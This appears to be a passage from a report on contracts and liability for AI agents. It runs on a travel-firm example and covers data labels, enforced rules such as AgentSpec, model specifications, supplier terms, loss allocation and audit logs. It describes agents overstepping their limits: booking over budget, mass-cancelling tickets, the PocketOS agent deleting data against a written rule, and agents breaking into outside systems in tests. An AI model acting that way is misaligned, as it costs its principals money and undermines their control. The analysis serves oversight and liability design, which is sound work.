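Suppose the calendars' label allows their data to go only to the client's travel manager and the agent's flight search. The agent works out from a calendar that an employee visits Boston every month, and mentions this in a hotel pitch. The pitch inherits the label, so the system blocks the agent from sending it to the manager at the travel firm who wanted it.

Strict inheritance would also block the flight booking, because the airline isn't on the list and a flight that lands at 11:00 reveals something about a meeting at noon. The firm needs an exception, which researchers call declassification, so that the agent can release the chosen flight but not the calendar entry used to choose it.

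Labels are harder to use with a language model, because anything the model has read might influence anything it writes. After opening one calendar, the agent might have to treat every later email as restricted. CaMeL, one of the systems that Zhou and Zhang survey, addresses this by separating planning from data processing. A program called an interpreter carries out the plan, tracks which values depend on which, and checks the rules at each tool call. GAAP, another system in the survey, keeps a history of disclosures so that restrictions can last from one task to the next.

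Even a perfect label enforces a purpose limit only indirectly, by controlling who receives the data. If the agent emails the hotel pitch to the client's travel manager, the label permits it because she is allowed to see the calendars, even though the firm has used them for marketing.

### From contracts in code to contracts for agents

Programmers have long used the word "contract" for specifications that are not legally binding. In design by contract, which Bertrand Meyer introduced in the 1980s, a routine in a program has a precondition that must be true before it runs and a postcondition that must be true afterwards. A booking routine might have the precondition that the traveller is on the client's list, and the postcondition that a ticket exists in the traveller's name. If the precondition is false, the fault is in the code that called the routine, but if the precondition was true and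 the postcondition is false, the fault is in the routine itself.

Engineers can sometimes prove that ordinary code meets its postconditions. A language model may answer the same request differently each time, so the surrounding program has to check each answer. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026) adapts Meyer's approach to this situation. It separates restrictions on when and with what inputs a program calls the model, restrictions in the prompt, and restrictions on which replies the program accepts. It also ranks them by how strongly the program makes them hold. In the travel example, the three levels might look like this:

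- **Prompt-only:** the agent's instructions include the sentence "Spend no more than $500."
- **Code-checked:** a program compares the price with $500 before it passes on the order.
- **Capability-bound:** the agent pays with a card that has a $500 limit.

The paper then compares the contract a call requires with the one the code implements. The travel firm could compare its client's contract with its own code in the same way, and would probably find several promises that appear only in a prompt.

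In *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026), a behavioural contract covers a whole task. It specifies the preconditions, the input, the acceptable outcomes, a procedure for judging the agent's work, and a set of limits. There can be many acceptable outcomes, including declining the task or referring it to a person. So if no economy seat costs less than $500, an agent can satisfy its behavioural contract by asking the travel manager what to do, without booking anything. Limits that several tasks share, or that change often, go in a separate document with its own version number. The travel firm could therefore keep one set of booking rules for all its clients and 40 sets of limits.

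These methods depend on an accurate description of what each tool does. Zhou and Zhang propose "effect contracts" that list the data a tool may read or send, who may receive it, and what the tool may change. If a hotel search tool starts forwarding travellers' names to an advertiser, its name and inputs stay the same, but its effects no longer match the description the firm approved.

### How well do enforced rules work?

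Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, introduced a small language for rules that run alongside an agent. In their example, a user asks an agent to send $100 to Bob, who is the user's son. Before any transfer, a rule checks whether the recipient is a verified family member and asks the user to confirm if not. The payment to the son goes through, while a transfer to a new colleague called Bob would prompt a question. A rule for the trip total could take the same form:

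```
rule @trip_total
trigger
  buy
check
  total_above_limit
enforce
  user_inspection
end
```

Here total_above_limit names a short program that somebody must write. It can use the agent's history as well as the current request, so it can add up earlier purchases. Besides asking the user, AgentSpec can stop the agent, have the model reconsider, or carry out a fixed action such as sending a notice. A rule can also run when the agent finishes its task, which would be a good time to check for required notices the agent has not sent.

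The researchers tested AgentSpec on three kinds of agent, first with rules they wrote themselves and then with rules written by OpenAI's o1 model.

| Agent | Researchers' rules | o1's rules |
|---|---|---|
| Writes and runs code | Flagged 333 of 422 programs | Caught 87% of risky cases |
| Controls a household robot | Stopped every hazardous task | Caught 71% of hazards, and 96% of its alarms were correct |
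| Drives a car | Prevented violations in all 8 scenarios | Prevented violations in 5 of 8 |

The rules worked better than the first result suggests, because 58 of the 89 programs they didn't flag came from two categories in which the agent's code didn't contain the flaw that the task had requested. Without those, the rules flagged about 91% of the rest. Some of the alarms were unnecessary, since the researchers inspected the flagged programs and let 58 of them run as harmless. The robot completed slightly fewer of its safe tasks with its rules (54%) than without them (59%).

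Wang and colleagues wrote their rules from descriptions of the risks they then tested. The results show that the language can express and enforce such rules, but a firm would also have to foresee how its agent might go wrong. Current models may write better rules than o1, which dates from 2024. If the travel firm relied on rules that caught 71% of breaches, it would still be liable for the rest.

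### Specifications in prose

The fifth clause, on reasonable care, has no trigger or threshold for a program to check. A company can instead describe the behaviour it wants in prose and put the text in the agent's prompt or use it to train the model. AI developers do this on a large scale. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which announced a new version of the spec on 29 October 2026, says the aim is for the model to use good judgement in situations that instructions don't explicitly address, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight.

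Much of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) concerns whose instructions count. The October 2025 version puts the company's own fixed rules first, followed by its system-level rules, the developer's instructions, the user's instructions and finally a set of defaults. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found this order fundamentally unchanged. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* defends the chain of command on the grounds that, if OpenAI trained models to choose which instructions to obey according to the company's own view of what is good, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

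The 2025 version also requires an agent to stay within an agreed "scope of autonomy", which covers its goals, the costs it may incur and when it must ask. The agent must never exceed this scope, even if a further step seems to be in the user's interest. In one example, a user wants a business trip to London, and before booking anything the agent proposes terms that include a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour limit for making the reservations. The document recommends recording the scope in fields like max_cost and latest_time, so the platform can enforce part of it in code. Any sub-agents must work under the same scope.

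Several parts of the 2026 version bear on the travel example:

- **The $900 flight.** The document warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", as Mowshowitz quotes it. The agent may correctly predict that the client would pay $900, but it should not treat its prediction as the client's decision.
- **The calendars.** A model "should not use or mention context merely because it is available", according to a passage quoted in KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026). It should also consider whether information that suits a private answer belongs in an email to other people.
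- **The upgrade.** Preferences that a model infers must never override explicit instructions of equal or higher rank. If the agent notices that a passenger likes business class, the client's economy rule still applies.
- **Sub-agents.** A model should not get round a prohibition by delegating the forbidden act.

The principle that a model should control the side effects of its actions used to be a fixed rule, but a user can now explicitly override it.

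The constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 relies more on comparing Claude to a conscientious professional. Such a person stays within the limits of their work and authority, takes care with the access others entrust to them, and doesn't deceive outsiders on an employer's behalf. Claude should also avoid high-stakes actions that the people it works for would forbid if it asked them. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with the Model Spec's rules of action.

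Prose can cover a promise that nobody has turned into a rule. An honest agent that reads American Airlines' ban on unapproved AI tools should stop and tell the client, even if the travel firm never thought to write a rule about it.

However, these documents mainly concern the people an agent works for. Under the 2025 Model Spec, text on a web page has no authority by default, which helps protect users from malicious instructions. For the same reason, an agent should treat an airline's notice banning bots as information, not as an order. The agent should consider third parties' interests when it interprets a request, but the client's instruction to book takes priority over the notice. A model can therefore follow the specification closely and still put its principal in breach of a contract with somebody else.

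Training a model on a specification also doesn't guarantee that the model will follow it. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the new version of its Model Spec, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers against more than 100 statements about how the models should behave, used models to judge the answers, and found consistency gaps of up to 20%. The tested models are now more than a year old, and one of the statements, about whether encouragement was realistic, has little to do with purchases.

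Code that checks the price will reject a $900 ticket every time, if the purchase goes through the check, but it will accept a $480 flight that leaves at 4 a.m. the night after a late meeting. A model trained on prose may flag the 4 a.m. flight as a problem, but it may also treat the $900 seat as justified. The firm has good reason to use both methods, and to avoid relying on prose for any limit it could enforce in code.

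### Where translation fails

Even the 24-hour clause is ambiguous. If the airline cancels at 09:00 and the firm learns of it at 14:00, the clause doesn't specify which time the 24 hours run from. The programmer has to choose one, and a court may later prefer the other. Writing the rule at least exposes the ambiguity while the firm and the client can still settle it amicably.

Other terms are vague on purpose. "Reasonable care" lets a court consider circumstances that nobody foresaw when the parties signed. The firm can approximate the term with rules for its agent, such as comparing at least three airlines and recording a reason for any fare more than 10% above the cheapest. An agent could follow both rules and still book a 25-minute connection that no competent clerk would risk. The parties could agree that following the rules counts as reasonable care. That would make the clause easy to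 monitor, but the client would have no claim if the traveller missed the connection.

Some facts never reach the software. If the travel manager approves a higher total by telephone, the trace contains no approval and the check blocks a proper purchase. If the airline tells only the passenger about a cancellation, the trace may never show that the firm has a duty to notify the manager. The firm could require all approvals to go through one system, but a manager in a hurry might still give approval by telephone.

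Exceptions cause a different problem. Suppose a storm strands an employee at midnight and the last seat home costs $900, which is over the $500 limit. The contract may have an exception for emergencies, and the client would probably want her home even if it doesn't. The programmer can add an emergency setting that lifts the limit, but has to decide who may turn it on. If the agent can, the limit depends on the agent's judgement again.

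Duties can also conflict. *Automated Reasoning in Deontic Logic* (2014) uses a theorem prover, a program that works out logical consequences, to test whether a set of norms is consistent. Such a program could detect the conflict between a clause that requires notice within 24 hours and one that forbids contacting the client's staff at weekends. It can't detect a conflict with a contract that nobody has translated into logic, such as a promise to the airline to keep the reason for a cancellation confidential.

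Many systems respond to a conflict by stopping. AgentSpec has a command for this, and under the 2025 Model Spec a model should default to inaction when two of the highest-ranking principles conflict. Stopping makes sense before an irreversible purchase, but it doesn't fulfil a duty to act. If the airline cancels on Saturday morning and the agent waits because of the weekend rule, the deadline passes on Sunday. The firm therefore needs someone who can resolve the conflict within 24 hours, and a rule for what the agent does if that person doesn't answer.

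## How are losses divided between customers and providers, and what proves what happened?

Rules for an agent won't prevent every breach, and someone has to pay for those that occur. If the travel firm's agent cancels the wrong tickets, the client will claim from the firm, and the firm will want to recover the money from whoever built the agent. If the firm rents the agent from a software supplier that pays a model supplier for access to a language model, there are five parties, including the client and the airline, and at least four contracts.

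| Contract | What each side promised | Where a claim can go |
|---|---|---|
| Client and travel firm | The firm: flights within the agreed limits. The client: payment. | The client claims from the firm, even if a supplier caused the breach. |
| Travel firm and software supplier | The supplier: software that works as documented. The firm: to set it up and supervise it. | The firm claims from the supplier, up to a cap. |
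| Software supplier and model supplier | The model supplier: access to a model. The software supplier: responsibility for what it builds. | The software supplier claims from the model supplier, up to another cap. |
| Client and airline | The airline: a seat. The client: the fare, and to obey the website's terms. | The airline claims from the client, which claims from the firm if the firm was at fault. |

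Each party in the chain normally claims against the party it has a contract with. The client has no contract with either supplier, and suppliers try to prevent clients from claiming against them directly. OpenAI's Services Agreement, for example, rules out any rights for third parties.

### What the suppliers' terms provide

OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services (AWS) all make business customers responsible for what their agents do. OpenAI's clause is the most explicit. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' terms, reports that OpenAI added it on 30 September 2026. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), last updated on 13 November, customers decide "what access, authority, and instructions" to give its agentic features, and are responsible for the resulting actions and purchases. They must also set appropriate limits, review what the agent does and promptly report payment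 errors to their bank or payment provider.

That clause seems to cover OpenAI's own agents. A company that builds an agent on an OpenAI model comes under the general Services Agreement. The May 2025 version makes the customer responsible for all activity under its account and for judging whether the model's output suits the customer's purpose. According to ConductAtlas, the current version, which dates from 1 January 2026, keeps the same twelve-month cap on liability.

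In November 2026, Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* had no clause about agents' actions. The customer was responsible for "all activity under its account" and had to decide where a person should review the model's output.

AWS makes customers responsible for activity under their accounts "regardless of whether the activities are authorized by you", unless AWS caused it by breaking the agreement. Its policy on AI services also makes them responsible for "actions taken, and failures to take action". In May 2026 AWS introduced terms for a service that lets agents make payments. Developers who use it accept full liability for transactions and disputes, according to ConductAtlas.

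The OpenAI and Anthropic terms differ more in what the suppliers promise. (An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's liability to outsiders.)

| Term | OpenAI, May 2025 agreement | Anthropic, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Warranty of performance | The service will match its documentation "in all material respects" | None |
| Supplier's indemnity | Intellectual property claims | Intellectual property claims |
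| Customer's indemnity | Claims about its applications, its content or its misuse of the service | Claims about its data, or about certain prohibited uses |
| General cap | Fees paid in the previous 12 months | Fees paid in the previous 12 months |
| Exceptions to the cap | Indemnities, unpaid fees, gross negligence and wilful misconduct | Indemnities |
| Trial ("beta") features | No liability | The lesser of $1,000 and 12 months' fees |

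Anthropic's figure for trial features comes from Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*. It matters for agents because suppliers often release new agent features as previews.

Neither company offers to indemnify a customer whose agent breaks a contract. The indemnities can even require a customer to cover the provider's losses. Suppose the client sues OpenAI over something the travel agent did. Under the 2025 agreement, the software supplier must cover OpenAI's liability and legal costs, because the claim concerns the supplier's application. The cap doesn't apply to indemnities, so the supplier could owe OpenAI far more than a year's fees.

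Individuals get similar terms. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) makes users responsible for all actions Claude takes for them and caps Anthropic's liability at six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater.

Large customers can negotiate better terms than these standard ones. *The Contract You Signed Before Your AI Agent Existed* (lawandkoffee) lists what some of them ask for, including higher shared caps, the right to audit the supplier's controls, a joint defence against outsiders' claims, and compulsory insurance. A travel firm with 40 clients probably has little bargaining power against a model supplier but may have some against a small software company.

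### A $2 million loss

Suppose the client is flying 1,000 employees to a conference. Two days beforehand, the agent mistakes their tickets for duplicates and cancels them all. The client has to rebook everyone at an extra $2,000 each, so it loses $2 million.

In the previous twelve months, the firm paid the software supplier $120,000, and the software supplier paid the model supplier $40,000. Assume that both contracts cap liability at twelve months' fees, that the firm's contract with the client has no cap, and that each supplier broke a promise to its own customer.

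| Party | Pays | Recovers at most | Bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel firm | $2,000,000 | $120,000 | $1,880,000 |
| Software supplier | $120,000 | $40,000 | $80,000 |
| Model supplier | $40,000 | Nothing | $40,000 |

The travel firm bears 94% of the loss even if the fault lay entirely in the model. If the firm had capped its liability at the $300,000 the client pays it each year, the client would bear $1.7 million and the firm $180,000. If the firm has no cap and goes bankrupt, the client could still lose most of the money.

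The firm could easily recover less than $120,000. The cap is only a maximum, and the firm must first prove that the supplier broke a promise, which is difficult if the supplier provides its software "as is". If the cap is based on fees already paid, a new customer that has paid $10,000 a month for two months could recover at most $20,000. OpenAI and Anthropic both exclude lost profits and other indirect losses, though OpenAI makes some exceptions. Anthropic also excludes the cost of buying substitutes, so under its terms a customer that had to replace tickets might get nothing for them.

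Courts don't enforce every cap on damages. In California, whose law governs OpenAI's and Anthropic's contracts with American customers, a statute prevents a business from avoiding responsibility for fraud or wilful injury. The state's supreme court held in 2025 that the statute also bars caps on damages for wilful injury but allows them for an ordinary breach of contract. In England, a 1977 statute lets courts reject an unreasonable cap in a business's standard terms. It may not help the two companies' British customers, because their contracts are under Irish law.

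### Who should bear the loss?

One argument for making the customer bear the loss is that it controls the agent's permissions. The travel firm knew the agent could cancel tickets, and it could have required a person to approve any cancellation of more than ten. The model supplier didn't know the conference existed. It also charges the same for a request that cancels 1,000 tickets as for one that drafts a birthday message, and it can't easily charge more for the riskier use. If suppliers had to pay for such losses, careful customers would pay higher prices to cover careless ones, and careless customers would have less reason to restrict their agents.

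The argument for making the provider bear losses is that it designed the agent's behaviour and can measure how often it goes wrong. In the tests of overreach, agents tended to repeat their mistakes on the same tasks, so a provider that tests its agent widely can find many of them before release. Each correction then protects every customer. The customer can't inspect the model, and may be unable to narrow the agent's permissions if the airline offers only bookings.write. Even a careful customer may rely on a faulty setting, such as the one in Claude that was supposed to require approval for email drafts.

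Economists often recommend placing a loss on whoever could have avoided it at the lowest cost. For the cancelled tickets, that is probably the firm if it turned off an approval step that its software offered. It is the software supplier if the firm turned the step on and the software skipped it. The model supplier's case for avoiding the loss is weakest when its model ignores a clear instruction that it was sold to follow, although a single limit in code could still have stopped the cancellation at less cost than retraining the model.

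*Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) similarly divides control between the developer who designs the agent's behaviour, the company that connects it to its systems, and the user who makes the request. Several companies can share the developer's part. In the PocketOS incident, the agent broke a written rule, PocketOS had left a powerful token where the agent could read it, and the hosting company deleted the data without asking for confirmation. Each could have prevented the loss, so a rule that places all of it on one party would excuse the others too easily.

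The standard terms place nearly all losses above a year's fees on the customer, whoever was at fault. A fairer cap would at least be higher for failures that only the supplier could have prevented.

### Claims outside the contract

A cap binds only the parties that agreed to it. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit points out that contracts between businesses and their vendors do not bind consumers or regulators (analysis summarised in PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?*, 2026). The client might therefore sue the model supplier for negligence, meaning causing harm by failing to take reasonable care.

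The main obstacle is that the client has lost only money. American courts generally don't allow negligence claims for purely financial loss, though the exceptions vary by state. In 1979 California's supreme court let a restaurant sue a builder whose delays had cost it business, although the builder's contract was with the landlord. The builder knew its work would affect that particular tenant, while a model supplier with millions of users has no such connection with the travel firm's client. English courts usually require the defendant to have taken on responsibility towards the claimant, which is just as hard to show. These obstacles mostly don't apply if an agent injures someone or damages property.

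A claimant would also have to show what reasonable care requires. Frankfurt Kurnit warns that conduct which seems reasonable today may look negligent once the industry has established standards. A supplier that measured how often its agent cancelled the wrong bookings, and told nobody, would find it hard to argue that it had taken reasonable care.

Some statutes let people sue a supplier they have no contract with. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California allowed job applicants to pursue discrimination claims against Workday, whose software screened them for employers, on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent. That theory depends on employment laws that cover an employer's agents, so it wouldn't help a client recover the cost of replacement tickets.

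The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault, and it expressly treats software as a product. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Manufacturers can't exclude this liability by contract, so lawandkoffee is right to expect the Directive to undermine the "as is" clauses in AI contracts where it applies. But it protects only individuals, and it covers only death, injury, property damage and data loss. It excludes property used exclusively for work, data used for professional purposes and purely financial losses.

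The client therefore can't use the Directive to recover its $2 million. Emily might be able to use it if her agent had permanently deleted her family photographs. She would still have to prove that the software was defective, but a court could order the supplier to disclose relevant evidence and presume a defect if the supplier refused.

### Is a published specification a promise?

Suppose the travel firm reads in OpenAI's Model Spec that an agent must stay within its agreed scope, and the agent then cancels 1,000 tickets that nobody mentioned. The firm would like to treat the Model Spec's statement about scope as a term of its contract.

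The firm could argue that a warranty in the 2025 agreement covers the Model Spec. OpenAI warrants that its services will match their "Documentation", which it defines as the documentation it provides to customers "or otherwise makes publicly available". The Model Spec is public and describes how the models should behave. OpenAI could reply that documentation means technical instructions, and that the Model Spec states aims its models don't yet fully meet. The agreement also lists the policies that form part of it, and the Model Spec is not on the list. A court or arbitrator could rule for either side, and even if the firm won, the cap would still apply.

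The same argument is much weaker against Anthropic. Its terms list the documents that make up the whole agreement, and Claude's constitution isn't one of them. The terms also disclaim any warranty that the model's output will be accurate or error-free.

A customer could instead claim that a published description misled it into signing, but it would normally need to show a false statement of fact. "We want our model to respect limits" is false only if the supplier doesn't want that. The customer could check a factual claim such as "In our tests, the model exceeded its limits in 1% of tasks" against the supplier's records.

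Consumers have more protection. Under EU law, digital services sold to consumers must have the qualities that people can reasonably expect, and courts consider the seller's public statements when deciding what people can expect. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can sue companies for unfair or deceptive practices. In 2024, Andrew Ferguson, now its chair, opposed the FTC's case against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake reviews. He argued that a product's capacity for misuse was not enough to justify a case. But he supported the case against DoNotPay for deceiving consumers about what its AI could do. By that reasoning, a company that publishes a specification and advertises that its agent follows it takes a greater legal risk than one that only sells an unreliable agent.

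In a draft policy statement on 1 July 2026, the FTC proposed the more controversial theory that developers probably deceive consumers if they steer a model towards goals that users don't expect. Fentonmiller (2026), in *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns*, objects that the draft identifies no deceived consumer and ignores the constitutional protection of speech. If the FTC adopts the policy, a developer could use a detailed specification to help show that it had disclosed how it steers the model, although many users would never read the specification.

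### The FTC on agents

At a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026, Ferguson compared agents to tools and rejected describing them as independent actors. He wants to apply existing law before Congress writes new rules. Five days later, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *FTC probes AI labs over potential risks to consumers*, an official announced that the FTC would demand information and testimony from Anthropic, OpenAI and METR, a group that evaluates AI systems. The investigation followed incidents in which agents broke into outside systems during tests.

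None of this is a rule about ordinary business agents. Ferguson's comparison prevents the companies from blaming the software, but it doesn't settle which of them should pay, which is the hardest question. A person who tells a tool to do something is responsible when the tool does it, but nobody told the travel agent to cancel the tickets.

Ferguson also said that "audit trails tell the real story" when a company claims to have lost control of its AI. Zweifel-Keegan, in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, reads this as an informal federal standard that will require companies to keep unalterable records of who authorised each task, what permissions the agent had and what limits applied. The FTC has not adopted such a standard, but a company in a contract dispute would want those records anyway.

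### What a record must show

Take the $900 flight. It could have at least three explanations, and the client's bill looks the same in each case.

| Explanation | Client's instruction | Limit that reached the agent | Approval | Who probably pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach | At most $500 | $500 | None | The firm, perhaps with a claim against its supplier |
| Bad configuration | At most $500 | $5,000, because the firm's staff mistyped it | None | The firm |
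| Unwise instruction, faithfully followed | "Whatever it costs" | No limit | Not required | The client |

To choose between them, an investigator needs to know which agent acted and for whom, what permissions it had at the time, what instruction it received, what it did, and whether anyone approved it. Microsoft recommends that logs record the agent's identity, its role and effective scope, the resource, the action, the user it acted for, the time, and an identifier that connects related events across systems. Those records would reveal a broad token but not a mistyped limit, so a company that expects contract disputes should also log the instruction and any approval. Microsoft also warns that a log of only the model's replies is useless to investigators because it omits the tool calls and access decisions behind them.

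A log entry for the $900 flight might look like this:

```json
{
  "time": "2026-12-08T14:32:07Z",
  "trip_id": "boston-0522",
  "agent": "travel-agent-07",
  "software_version": "4.2.1",
  "on_behalf_of": "client-travel-manager",
  "grant": {
    "id": "grant-551",
    "scope": "bookings.write",
    "max_price": null,
    "status": "active"
  },
  "instruction": {
    "message_id": "msg-8812",
    "text": "Economy to Boston on Tuesday, at most $500"
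  },
  "limit_given_to_agent": "500.00 USD",
  "action": {
    "tool": "book_flight",
    "traveller": "employee-0522",
    "cabin": "economy",
    "price": "900.00 USD"
  },
  "approval": null,
  "result": "ticket issued"
}
```

The instruction and the limit match, the price exceeds both, and nobody approved the exception, which indicates overreach. But the grant had no maximum price, so the software supplier could argue that the firm should have set one. That argument fails if the airline's system has no field for a maximum price, unless the firm could have checked the price in its own software.

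Chen and colleagues distinguish two kinds of proof that are easy to confuse in such an entry. Grant-layer authority is what the agent may do in principle, such as book flights. Execution-layer evidence is a verifiable record, made at the moment of a critical action, that ties a person's explicit consent to its details. For the $900 flight, the travel manager would sign a statement naming the passenger, the flight and the price, and the airline or payment company would check it before completing the purchase. The log entry above shows only grant-layer authority.

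In another of their examples, four agents handle an insurance claim in turn, and the last one pays the customer. Its record should connect the amount and the recipient with the original claim and with every earlier delegation. OAuth has no standard format for such evidence. The signed payment mandates in AP2 come close for purchases, but nothing equally developed exists for deleting a file or cancelling a ticket.

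### What logs cannot prove

The travel firm writes its own log, so it could alter an entry after a dispute begins. One protection is to link the entries. If eₙ is the newest entry and H is a function that turns data into a short code, the firm computes

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, eₙ)

and sends each new code to the client. If the firm later edits an old entry, every later code changes and no longer matches the client's copies. This protects entries only after the firm has made them. It can't show that an entry was true in the first place, or that the firm recorded everything.

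Some facts never enter the log, such as an approval by telephone. If the travel manager clicked "Allow", the log records the click but not whether she read the price. The log may also show that the agent opened a calendar to schedule a flight and wrote a hotel pitch an hour later, without showing whether the calendar influenced the pitch.

A log also cannot show why a model acted as it did. When questioned after the deletion, the PocketOS agent wrote a "confession" listing the principles it had violated. This text may not describe what caused the deletion, although headlines treated it as an explanation. Repeating the task with the same model, instructions and tools is often better evidence, because it shows whether the agent tends to make that mistake. The investigator needs the exact versions to do this, and the supplier may have withdrawn them.

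Evidence can also be lost when a contract ends. OpenAI's agreement provides for deleting a customer's content within thirty days of termination, unless the parties agree otherwise or the law requires OpenAI to keep it. A customer that ends its contract after an incident could therefore lose records it needs. But it can't keep every record forever, because some, such as a log of employees' journeys, are personal data that it needs a reason to keep.

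### Clauses for a contract about an agent

The travel firm and its client could settle many of these questions in advance. These draft clauses would need adapting to the governing law:

1. The firm may spend at most $500 on each trip, including upgrades and fees. No credential, permission or software setting increases this limit.
2. The firm will enforce the limit in software before each purchase. It will tell the client in writing about any other limit that it can't enforce this way.
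3. Only the travel manager may approve an exception. The request must show the passenger, the flight and the total price, and silence is not approval.
4. The agent may not cancel more than ten tickets in a day without the travel manager's approval.
5. The firm will not use a website whose terms forbid automated bookings unless it has the website's written permission.
6. The firm will record each purchase and cancellation with the agent's identity, the grant, the instruction, the action and any approval. It will keep these records for two years and give the client a copy within five working days of a request.
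7. If either party reports an incident, the firm will suspend the agent's access, preserve the records and ask its suppliers to do the same, even if the contract ends.
8. The firm is liable for replacement tickets and cancellation charges that result from an action outside these limits, up to $2 million per incident, and will carry insurance for that amount.

The first clause prevents the firm from treating a broad token as consent and settles whether the limit covers the $300 upgrade. The eighth clause lists replacement tickets so that nobody can later call them an indirect loss.

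The firm should then seek matching terms from its software supplier. If it accepts $2 million of liability to the client while the supplier's liability is capped at $120,000, it could have to cover up to $1.88 million of a loss caused by the supplier's mistake. A supplier may refuse to match the full amount but accept a higher cap for one defined failure, such as the software skipping an approval step the customer has turned on.

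If the firm relies on a behavioural specification, the contract should attach a dated copy and state the important parts as measurable requirements. For example, the supplier could promise that the agent will exceed a stated spending limit in no more than one of 1,000 agreed test bookings, and promise to repeat the test whenever it changes the model. If the agent failed the test, the firm could end the contract and get a refund.
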